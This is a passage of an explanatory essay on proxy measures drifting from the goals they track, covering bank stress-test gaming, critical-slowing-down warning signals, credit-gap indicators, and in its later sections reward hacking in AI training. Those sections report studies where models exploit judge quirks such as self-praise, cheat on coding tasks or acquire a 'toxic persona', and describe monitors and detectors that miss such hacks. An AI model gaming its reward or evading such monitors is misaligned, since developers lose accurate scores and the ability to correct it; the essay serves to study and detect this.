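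The Fed's stress testing shows some sign of the freezing that affected OFHEO. In February 2026, the Fed kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so it could first take comments on the models. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that this left the buffers at outdated levels. The 2026 test measured the banks' current risks, but its results did not change any bank's requirement. This one-year delay during a transition is much milder than OFHEO's record of never updating. The yearly comment process will show whether the delays continue.

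### Does secrecy work?

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, by the economists Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, treats keeping the regulator's model secret as a trade-off. Banks game the model if the regulator reveals it, but if it is secret, a cautious bank may avoid useful loans for fear that they will make it fail the test. The regulator can reduce that fear by making a secret test easier to pass, but some disclosure may still be best, for example when capital shortfalls do little harm. The paper leaves open whether secrecy or some disclosure is better for American banks, and nobody has measured the gaming and the lost lending well enough to settle it.

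The evidence suggests that banks adapt to the tests when they can. Barr reports that in the late 2010s some banks bought cheap, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. These contracts reduced projected losses by billions of dollars, but renewing them in a real downturn would have become prohibitively expensive. In Europe, where banks run their own models, Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. They found that the banks whose losses would have risen most under the 2016 scenario also had the model changes that reduced losses most.

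The recession contracts are also evidence that secrecy gives little protection to a test that hardly changes from year to year, because banks bought them while the Fed's full models were still confidential. The banks only needed to guess that the next scenario would be another deep recession. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank could learn a lot about its next result from its last one.

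The Fed can prevent some gaming by revealing a scenario only after the date of the balance sheets it will test, so that banks can't rearrange their loans to suit it. The 2026 test lacked this protection, because the Fed proposed the scenario in October 2025 and tested balance sheets from the end of December, which left banks about two months to adjust. The second market shock in the new rules also makes gaming harder, since a contract that pays out in one shock may be worthless in the other. Neither measure prevents banks from gaming a loss model that stays the same for years. Such a model gives them the advantage carmakers had with Europe's old driving cycle, which they knew second by second.

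Barr proposes that the Fed stop using the test to set capital requirements. The Fed would replace the buffers with fixed requirements of about the same size and keep its models private, since the legal argument for publishing them would no longer apply. It could then try several unusual scenarios each year, and a bank would gain less from a result that overstated its strength. However, fixed requirements fit individual banks less well, so a safe bank might have to hold more capital than it needs, while a risky bank might hold too little. Barr would let the Fed set individual requirements in exceptional cases, which would bring back some of the discretion that banks sued over.

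A supervisor could also publish one model for setting capital and keep a second one private as a check. If banks were fitting their balance sheets to the public model, its projected losses would fall over the years while those of the private model stayed the same or rose. The comparison would show which banks had changed their holdings in ways that reduce projected losses only in the public model, and examiners could start with those banks. It wouldn't show which model was closer to the truth.

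## Early-warning signals: market crashes and banking crises

A supervisor who runs a stress test must first choose a disaster scenario, and the one OFHEO chose for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was too mild. Early-warning signals are supposed to work without a scenario. If markets, lakes and climates all change in some recognizable way shortly before they collapse, an analyst could spot the change in ordinary data without knowing what will cause the collapse.

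The best-known candidate for an early-warning signal is *critical slowing down*. Some systems have a tipping point, beyond which they move abruptly to a different state. As a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly from small shocks. Climate scientists and ecologists had some success with this idea in the 2000s, and in a 2009 review in Nature, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues suggested that it might apply to financial markets too.

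### Why recovery slows

A ball at the bottom of a deep bowl rolls back quickly after a nudge. If the bowl gradually flattens, the same nudge sends the ball farther and it takes longer to return. Once one side has flattened completely, the ball rolls away. The simplest model of the ball's wobbling is

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise

where x is the distance from the resting point, a is the share of that distance still left one step later, and the noise is a fresh random shock with variance σ² at every step. A flatter bowl means a larger a.

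Once the wobbling has settled into a steady pattern, its variance V is the same at every step. The new shock is independent of the old position, so V = a²V + σ², which gives

V = σ² / (1 − a²)

| a | Share of a shock left after five steps | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33σ² |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96σ² |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26σ² |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.3σ² |

The *autocorrelation*, the correlation between each value and the one before it, equals a in this model. Both numbers should therefore rise as the tipping point approaches, and an analyst can calculate both from past data without knowing anything about the bowl.

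How much notice this gives depends on the system. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, use a standard equation for a market that can crash:

du/dt = −h + 3u − u³

Here u is the market level and h is the downward pressure on it. For small h, the market has a high resting level and a low one. When h reaches 2, the high one disappears and the market crashes. Near the high level, the market recovers from small shocks at a rate of 3u² − 3, and its variance is inversely proportional to that rate.

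| Pressure h | High resting level u | Recovery rate | Variance compared with h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 4.0 | 1.5 times |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.2 | 5.2 times |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | grows without limit |

Halfway to the crash, the variance has grown by only half, which would be hard to notice in noisy data. Most of the increase comes close to the crash, so if the pressure rises quickly, there may not be enough time to measure it.

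### What the theory takes for granted

The formulas assume that the system is near a stable resting point, that something is slowly pushing it toward a tipping point, and that the shocks are small and of constant strength. If the typical shock doubles in size while a stays at 0.5, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.33, about what it would be if a had risen to 0.9 instead. The two cases then differ only in their autocorrelation. A single large shock can also knock the ball out of a deep bowl, with no warning in either number.

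The analyst also has to choose the right quantity to measure, because the signal appears only in quantities closely tied to the part of the system that is slowing down, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026). The same paper adds that the classical indicators often fail to give reliable forecasts. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that stable fluctuations elsewhere in the system can hide the signal, so its absence is not evidence of safety.

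Slowing can also occur without a tipping point. Till Wagner and Ian Eisenman showed this in 2015 with a climate model in which Arctic sea ice shrinks smoothly as the world warms, yet the autocorrelation of the summer ice still rises. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) argues that even where there is a tipping point, slower recovery doesn't measure how close the system is to escaping from its present state.

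### Stock markets before crashes

Guttal and colleagues looked for slowing in three American share indices and two European ones. For the Dow Jones, they studied the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. They took the index's values for the 1,000 trading days up to its peak, which came at least a month before each crash, and subtracted a smoothed trend. Then they calculated autocorrelation and variance over a moving window of 500 days and checked whether each had risen steadily in the final year.

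Autocorrelation showed little or no upward trend before crashes in any of the five indices, but variance rose, most clearly in the Dow. Guttal and colleagues conclude that the shocks grew stronger while the market recovered from them as quickly as before, so the market crashed without being near a tipping point.

Rising variance might still be useful as a warning, whatever the reason for it. To see how often it misled, they searched 115 years of Dow Jones data for similarly strong rises and found sixteen. They count nine as warnings and seven as false alarms, with no crash missed. Their list of dates allows a stricter count:

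| Strong rises in variance, Dow Jones | Number |
|---|---|
| Began within a year before the crash of 1929, 1987 or 2008 | 3 |
| Began within a year before a lesser crisis | 4 |
| Began more than three years before the crash of 1929 or 2000 | 2 |
| No crisis nearby | 7 |

An investor who sold in December 1995, when the signal for the 2000 crash began, would have missed most of the boom. One of the lesser crises was in Israel in 1983, and it is hard to see why American share prices would have predicted it. The result also depends on the measure. Volatility, which traders calculate from daily percentage changes, did not rise consistently in either the Dow or the S&P 500 before the 2000 crash.

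In September 2015, variance was rising strongly in the NASDAQ and the German DAX, and Guttal and colleagues ended their paper by saying that a crisis could be near if the rise continued for a few months. Shares fell in early 2016 and then recovered, and no financial crisis followed.

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, ran a similar test on four crises: the crash of October 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the crisis of 2008. They used six series of daily data, including share indices, a measure of credit risk and a measure of expected volatility. For each series they calculated three indicators over two periods, giving 36 trends. About two thirds of these were downward, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

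Nearly all 36 trends looked statistically significant at first. But each 100-day moving window shares 99 days with the next, so the indicator drifts slowly even when nothing is happening, and any drift looks like a trend. To correct for this, Diks and colleagues built 1,000 artificial price series from randomly drawn daily returns and counted how many produced an equally strong upward trend in the indicator. After this correction, two of the 36 trends passed the usual 5% test. One of these disappeared when they fixed a flaw in how the indicator handled extreme values.

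The one remaining result was the rise in autocorrelation before the 1987 crash, with a p-value of 0.045. Chance alone would produce about two such results on average in 36 independent tests. Autocorrelation rose for many choices of window and smoothing within the last 200 trading days before the crash, but it fell over the last 500.

Diks and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. Economists usually model share prices as something close to a random walk, in which a is already near 1 and has little room to rise. Traders, unlike fish or ice, also think ahead, so if they came to trust a warning signal, they would sell when it appeared and might bring on the crash sooner.

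Some results are more favorable. Diks and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Tan and Cheong, who reported strong signs of critical slowing down in the American housing market around the subprime crisis and weaker ones around the Asian and dot-com crises. House prices adjust slowly, and housing attracts fewer fast traders than shares do, so it is at least plausible that the theory works there. Guttal and colleagues, however, say it is unclear whether a positive result they mention from housing data would hold under other settings.

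The theory did no better in recent data on small investors. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) used 20-day windows of their trades to predict when the effect of institutional trading on prices would change direction. The signals scored between 0.504 and 0.560, where the score is the chance that a signal ranks a random moment before a change above a random quiet one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1. Twenty days is a short window, though. An autocorrelation calculated from 20 values has a standard error of about 0.2, so a real increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would be hard to detect.

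### Cases chosen because they collapsed

Most of these studies begin with a famous collapse and look backward. In 2012, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings compared this to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent with the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence.

Suppose there are 1,000 markets, none near a tipping point, and 20 crash through bad luck. Those 20 are likely to have had several shocks in the same direction shortly before. A run of shocks pushes the ball far up the side of the bowl, which raises the variance and the autocorrelation. A researcher who studies only the 20 will find "warnings" before many of the crashes, although nothing was slowing down. Researchers can avoid this error by applying the same test to quiet periods, as Guttal and colleagues did with their century of Dow Jones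 data, which is how they found the seven false alarms.

The same problem affects some of the best-known evidence from nature. In 2008, Vasilis Dakos and colleagues found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. All eight were known transitions, so they can't show how often autocorrelation rises when no transition follows.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the lake before anyone knows what will happen to it. Starting in 2008, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a lake in Michigan until its food web changed, and left a neighboring lake alone for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. In a later experiment, Michael Pace and colleagues fertilized the same lake until the indicators signaled an algal bloom, then stopped, and the bloom died down. This is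 one of the few cases in which anyone has acted on such a signal in time. The researchers knew in advance which change to expect, took frequent measurements and controlled the cause.

Without those advantages, the record is poor. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested the indicators on plankton data from lakes around the world. They found few real tipping points, and most indicators did no better than chance. An earlier study of five freshwater cases, which Diks and colleagues cite, concluded that successful monitoring requires understanding the mechanism beforehand. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports another negative result, for honey bee colonies.

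### Credit booms and banking crises

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, start from a specific theory of what goes wrong. In a boom, households and companies borrow too much against rising property prices, and when prices fall, many of them can't repay. The main indicator is the *credit-to-GDP gap*:

credit gap = (credit / GDP) − its long-run trend

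If a country's households and companies owe 150% of GDP and the trend is 138%, the credit-to-GDP gap is 12 percentage points. The BIS calculates the trend only from data up to the date in question, to avoid hindsight. It also counts credit from all lenders, so a bank can't make the gap smaller by moving its loans to a less regulated company.

BIS researchers typically set the alarm at the level that gives the fewest false alarms while still catching at least two thirds of crises within the next three years. For the credit gap, this level has been around 10 points. Their studies have scored the indicator at roughly 0.8 on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.5. In 2014, Mathias Drehmann and Mikael Juselius found that the credit gap works best several years before a crisis, while the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments is a better guide in the last year or two before one.

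This is far better than the record of slowing-down indicators in share prices, but it probably overstates how well the credit gap predicts crises. The researchers used the same crises to help choose the indicator and its threshold, and many were national versions of the 2008 crisis, so they don't count as independent successes. There have also been clear false alarms. China's gap reached about 30 points in early 2016, three times the threshold, and no systemic banking crisis followed within three years.

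Under the international bank rules of 2010, regulators use the credit gap to guide how much extra capital banks must build up in booms. The suggested requirement starts when the gap passes 2 points and reaches its maximum, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. National authorities may overrule the guide, sometimes for good reason. Britain's gap stayed far below zero for years after 2008 because the earlier boom had pulled up the trend, but the Bank of England still raised the requirement in 2017.

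### What an alarm is worth

Crises are rare, and this limits any warning signal, however good the theory behind it. Suppose 4% of years come just before a banking crisis. A signal goes off in 80% of those years and in 10% of the others. In 1,000 years of data, collected from many countries, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Year before a crisis | 32 | 8 |
| Any other year | 96 | 864 |

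Only 32 of the 128 alarms are right, or one in four. In general, with a base rate p, a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, the chance that an alarm is right is

pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Catching every crisis would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% would raise it to about 63%, because quiet years far outnumber crisis years.

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. The chance of a crisis is 4% overall, but it rises to 25% when this alarm sounds and falls to just under 1% when it doesn't. After an alarm, a precaution that would reliably prevent the crisis is worth taking if it costs less than a quarter of the damage. Asking banks for somewhat more capital may well meet that condition, but closing them down would not.

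### A gap can grow without a tipping point

For the problem of drifting scores, false alarms are not the main difficulty. A proxy gap can widen smoothly, and then the theory of critical slowing down predicts no signal at all. Suppose the gap grows by c points every quarter, plus some random variation:

g(t) = c · t + x(t)

where x follows the same rule as the ball in the bowl, with a constant a. An analyst who subtracts the trend, as both of the stock market studies did, is left with x. Its variance is σ²/(1 − a²) and its autocorrelation is a, and neither depends on c. The gap could reach 5 points or 50 without changing either indicator.

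Recovery from disturbances doesn't slow in these cases because the systems aren't losing stability. The gap between European cars' laboratory and road emissions widened for about fifteen years because engineers kept getting better at designing for the test. At Davis-Besse, the measured leak rate rose because more water was leaking. Subtracting the trend would remove what an inspector needs to see.

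The signals also need data, and nobody is measuring a latent gap. Anyone with a record of the gap could look at it directly. An analyst with only the proxy would look for slower recovery in the score, but manipulation may well make a score *less* variable. Gujarat's auditors reported dust readings crowded just below the legal limit, and the rates banks submitted for LIBOR in 2008 were suspiciously alike. In both cases, checking for too little variation would have been more useful than waiting for variation to rise.

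Critical slowing down might be more useful for predicting the collapse that follows once people discover the gap. A bank run has a tipping point, since each depositor who leaves gives the others more reason to leave. But exposure often comes as a single piece of news, such as EY's refusal to approve Wirecard's accounts. Such news is a large shock to a system that may have looked stable the day before, and the theory doesn't predict any warning signs in that case.

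### Signals in AI training

AI training looks like a better place to search for early signals, because researchers can record hundreds of measurements at every step and repeat the same run many times. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

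*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the proxy gap is visible throughout. One AI judge scored each answer normally, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen quirk, such as self-praise. The model trained on the sum of the score and the bonus, so the average bonus was the gap. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the quirk.

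Even when the gap was visible, it was hard to say when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues tried twelve combinations of thresholds, and the estimated start for one formatting quirk ranged from step 301 to step 443. They report ranges because exploitation emerges gradually. Once it was under way, though, it usually spread fast, and the quirk's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in almost every run.

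A surge like that doesn't require a tipping point. Suppose a model cheats in 0.1% of its answers at first, and the odds of cheating double every 20 steps because it earns more reward. The share of answers that involve cheating is 3% after 100 steps, 51% after 200 and 89% after 260. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, even though the share seems to jump suddenly on a chart. The honest state doesn't lose stability, because it was never stable. A random sample of 100 answers at step 100 would have a 96% chance of including at least one cheat, but the reader would have to recognize it.

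In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast reward hacking with a more detailed model of this kind of growth. For each coding problem, their simulator tracks the chances that the AI solves it, cheats or does something else, and how each outcome changes those chances later, including on other problems. They fitted the simulator to ten training runs of a small model, then used it to predict when at least half of a larger model's answers would be cheating under eight training plans not used in the fitting.

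The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating it from five real runs of the same plan gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much by chance. How often a model cheated before training was a poor predictor of how soon cheating would take over. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that nearly doubled the time before cheating took over. The method seems practical for forecasting how a known gap will grow, but it can't reveal a hidden one because it relies on a program that already detects the cheating. The experiments covered two loopholes that the researchers knew about.

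Engineers also watch for trouble during a training run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, lists measurements that it says usually give a warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down. One is entropy, which measures how varied the model's word choices are. Another is the spread of rewards among answers to the same question. When the spread falls toward zero, the model has nothing left to learn from, so falling variance is the danger sign here. A third is how far the model has moved from its original version. The guide describes a sudden jump in this distance as often a sign of reward hacking. These measurements are most useful when the reward is about to collapse. A successful hack keeps the reward rising, so the breakdown that the other measurements are meant to predict may never happen.

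The closest parallel to a tipping point in this research is *grokking*, a welcome change in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Until then, its training score overstates its ability, and grokking closes that gap. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, looked for a signal beforehand by updating a network on two batches of examples in both possible orders. If the order makes no difference, the surface that training moves across is locally flat, and a growing difference means it has become curved.

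On a task of translating commands into actions, this measure rose between 800 and 112,000 steps before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, and Xu detected no signal in the twelfth. Because the range is so wide, the signal is of little use for predicting when grokking will happen. Xu also fits a formula in which the lead time depends on when grokking happens. The excellent fit was almost guaranteed, because the signal nearly always came within the first 3,000 steps on this task, which makes the lead time in slow runs almost equal to the grokking time. False alarms may also be a problem. The alarm requires a tenfold rise in the measure and a minimum level, and Xu mentions earlier control runs that never grokked even though the measure rose 30- to 50-fold.

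Researchers at OpenAI examined a model's internal activity instead. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good data and deliberately bad data, such as insecure code or wrong health advice. With enough bad data, the models also behaved badly on unrelated questions. The team found a pattern of internal activity, which they named the "toxic persona", that separated misbehaving models from well-behaved ones.

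This pattern grew much stronger when just 5% of the data was bad. The behavioral tests still showed 0% misbehavior at that level, and first detected misbehavior at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The pattern also strengthened in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which showed 0% misbehavior on the same tests. Unlike critical slowing down, this signal does not depend on an approaching tipping point, so it could in principle reveal a gap that widens smoothly.

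In the first experiment, though, the lead is measured by the amount of bad data across separately trained models, not by time within one run. The researchers also knew which kind of misbehavior they were looking for when they picked out the pattern. If the pattern appeared in a new model that passed every test, a developer couldn't yet tell whether the tests had missed a problem or the alarm was false. Settling that would take a record of many such models, including those that never went on to misbehave.

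## Ground truth in AI training: reward models and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can judge a warning signal in AI training only by comparing it with the ground truth. For a chatbot, the ground truth is usually what people think of its answers after reading them carefully. Training requires scores for far more answers than people can read, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model to predict the rest.

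People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, usually through a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts about a 73% chance that people prefer A. The developer can then score any number of answers cheaply and train the chatbot to produce high-scoring ones. The score is a proxy for human judgment, and the chatbot in training is the optimizer. But the reward model learned only from answers people compared, and training makes the chatbot's answers less and less like those.

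### Plotting the gap with a stand-in

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to plot how far a reward model's score diverges from the ground truth. Using human raters would have required an enormous number of ratings, so the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the "gold" standard. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of the comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against a proxy and graded the results with the gold model.

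The simplest way to optimize is *best-of-n*: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means harder optimization. To put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the optimized system's choice of answers has moved from the original model's. For each answer the optimized system gives, one asks how many times likelier that answer has become, takes the natural logarithm and averages the results. Zero means that nothing has changed. A system that gives only the answers in some set that the original model hit 1% of the time has made each of them a hundred times likelier, so its KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 units, called nats. For best-of-n it is

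KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of this distance, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

α describes how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and β how quickly the damage builds up. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). By d = α/β the score is back where it started. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the proxy score rises linearly as 1.2d.

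| Answers to choose from (n) | KL, nats | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

As the number of answers increases from 148 to 60,000, the proxy score rises by more than half, while the gold score loses a third of what it had gained. Someone looking only at the proxy scores could not tell where the gold score starts to fall.

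Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning they fitted a different curve, d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning used much more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so distances in nats aren't directly comparable between the two methods. In a separate explanation of this work, OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL distance of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

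Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Making the optimized model larger moved the peak surprisingly little, although Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. Subtracting a KL-distance penalty from the reward, a common safeguard, did no better in their setup than stopping sooner.

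Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, because ordinary bell-curve noise in the proxy would never lower that score. For example, a reward model may have learned from moderately long answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

### Can the curve predict its own peak?

A developer who knew α and β could stop at the right moment, but estimating them requires measuring the gold score. In principle, two measurements are enough. Dividing the curve by d gives a straight line, R/d = α − βd, so the developer could calculate α and β from the table's values at n = 4 and n = 16 and find that the peak is at d = 2.

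In practice, small measurement errors make the forecast unreliable. If each of the two gold scores could be off by 0.05, the predicted peak could lie anywhere from about 1.4 to more than 5. Even that precision would take roughly 1,500 human ratings per point, assuming the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Measurements closer to the peak would help a lot, so it seems wiser to keep sampling human judgments during training than to extrapolate from early measurements.

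Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approached the problem from the amount of data. They proved, for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, that the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL distance, M is the number of human comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this ceiling. Ten times as much data raises the useful distance by only about 2.3 nats.

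They then repeated the 2022 experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score each proxy could reach rose in line with √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence that the benefit of data grows slowly than that this exact formula is right.

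Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in these methods too, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning described it well. Correcting for the length of answers didn't reduce the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

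### The gold model is a proxy too

In all of these experiments a model stood in for people. The full gap therefore has two parts:

proxy − human goal = (proxy − gold) + (gold − human goal)

The 2022 experiment measured the first part and set the second to zero by definition, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. Human labels can also miss what people want, as when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, the gold curve will keep rising after answers have become too long for human readers, and the real peak will come before α/(2β). Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

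Researchers now use the same design to detect problems in *rubric-based* training, where an AI judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the answers every 20 training steps. One useful measure is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge marks as unmet. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth, but argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't make their scores diverge during training.

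That is correct, but it protects more against false alarms than against missed problems. A preference that both judges share, such as one for confident prose, can raise both scores and leave the gap between them small.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to reduce such shared biases by using three frontier models from different companies and counting a criterion as met only if all three agree. This makes the reference strict. If each model accepts 95% of the criteria that an answer actually meets, and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 86% of them. A training judge that also accepts 95% would appear nine points too generous before any training. Requiring unanimity also doesn't correct mistakes that all three make.

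### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule that requires no measurement of the true reward during training. In the derivation, each way of behaving is a point in a space whose coordinates record how often the system takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in this space. The possible behaviors fill a region with flat walls because, for example, no frequency can be negative.

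Training starts inside the region and moves in the proxy's direction. The true reward rises too if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When training reaches the region's boundary, it has to move along it, and this new direction may lower the true reward even though the proxy is still rising.

The slide shows up in the proxy itself, because each unit of change in behavior now earns less proxy reward. The rule is to stop when

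(gain in proxy reward) / (change in behavior) < sin θ · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the gain per unit when training heads straight along the proxy, and θ is the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward.

Suppose θ is 30 degrees. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, so training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit falls below half its initial value. If the wall forces a path 70 degrees away from the proxy, the gain falls to 0.34 of its initial value, so training stops. In the worst case, the true reward points 30 degrees the other way, 100 degrees from the path, and every further step would lower it by 0.17. Stopping avoids that loss but may give up a larger gain, because the true reward could also point 30 degrees toward the path, and then every further step would raise it by 0.77.

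Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids of at most 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented this every time, but it is cautious, and stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world.

The user must also supply θ, which means knowing in advance how wrong the proxy could be. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the way the proxy was learned or from expert judgments of the true reward. Those expert judgments are again a sample of the ground truth. Language models pose a further obstacle because nobody can list how often a model would produce every possible text, and estimates from samples are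 noisy.

A newer method has a similar requirement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes a correlation between proxy and true reward, and trains the system to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. Its worst-case results were better than an earlier method's in five simulated settings. But the assumed correlation describes only the behavior of a reference system, so it doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be for actions that system never takes, and hard optimization tends to find such actions.

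### Detectors and their error rates

Even if nobody can say in advance when to stop training, it might be possible to detect when reward hacking begins. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines the results of six detectors. One compares the ratio of proxy reward to true reward with its normal value. Another raises an alarm when the correlation between the two rewards drops by more than 0.5. The tests covered 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated walking robots.

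Experts labeled 2,156 episodes and judged that 21.3% of them, about 459, contained reward hacking. The combined detector caught about 375 of these, a *recall* of 81.7%. It also raised about 103 false alarms, so 78.4% of its alarms were right, which is its *precision*. It typically took about 12 episodes to react.

As with alarms about banking crises, the precision would be much lower if hacking were rare. If only 1% of episodes involved it, about one alarm in eight would be right. Its best components also need the true reward as an input. Game designers can program one, but a chatbot's developer usually can't, so the method works mainly where the gap is not latent to begin with. (The paper is also inconsistent about its data, describing the 2,156 labeled episodes in one place as free of hacking, so its comparisons with rival detectors deserve some caution.)

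Other detectors are language models that classify transcripts of a system's behavior as cheating or not, without access to any true score. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets into one benchmark and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 transcripts. The best model scored 0.962 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. At a fixed threshold, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified 93.4% of the transcripts correctly and flagged 2.2% of the clean ones as cheating, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of the clean ones.

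The four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long transcripts, in which a model uses tools over many steps. They mostly erred by missing hacks, with recall about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues point out that these datasets differ from the others in several ways, so transcript length may not be the reason. Training a small model as a specialist detector improved its performance on five of six datasets it had not seen, but made it clearly worse on the sixth.

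Identifying when hacking began is harder than recognizing that it happened. In experiments that added a hidden bonus for quirks such as self-praise, Wang and colleagues asked detectors to identify when the hacking had started. General-purpose coding agents often noticed a problem but placed its start far too early or too late. Two fixed monitors that read the training record step by step raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Showing them the proxy score didn't make them more accurate in the other three, which is what one would expect if the score looks like success throughout.

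### Stress-testing the evaluator

Developers can also test the judge directly by changing something that shouldn't affect the score and checking whether it does. Suppose training raises a chatbot's average score from 60 to 72. An editor then rewrites the new answers in the plainer style of the old ones, keeping the content the same. If the rewritten answers score 63, nine of the twelve points came from style. This test doesn't require knowing the right score, only that both versions should get the same one. But if the editor drops a useful detail, a real improvement in content will look like an effect of style, so people should compare a sample of the pairs.

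In RH-Detect, Quan and colleagues tested the same judges as detectors on the same transcripts, with and without the model's reasoning before its answers. Removing the reasoning raised one small judge's score from 0.779 to 0.849 and lowered a stronger judge's from 0.977 to 0.950. A detector's published accuracy therefore applies to one model reading one format, and a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

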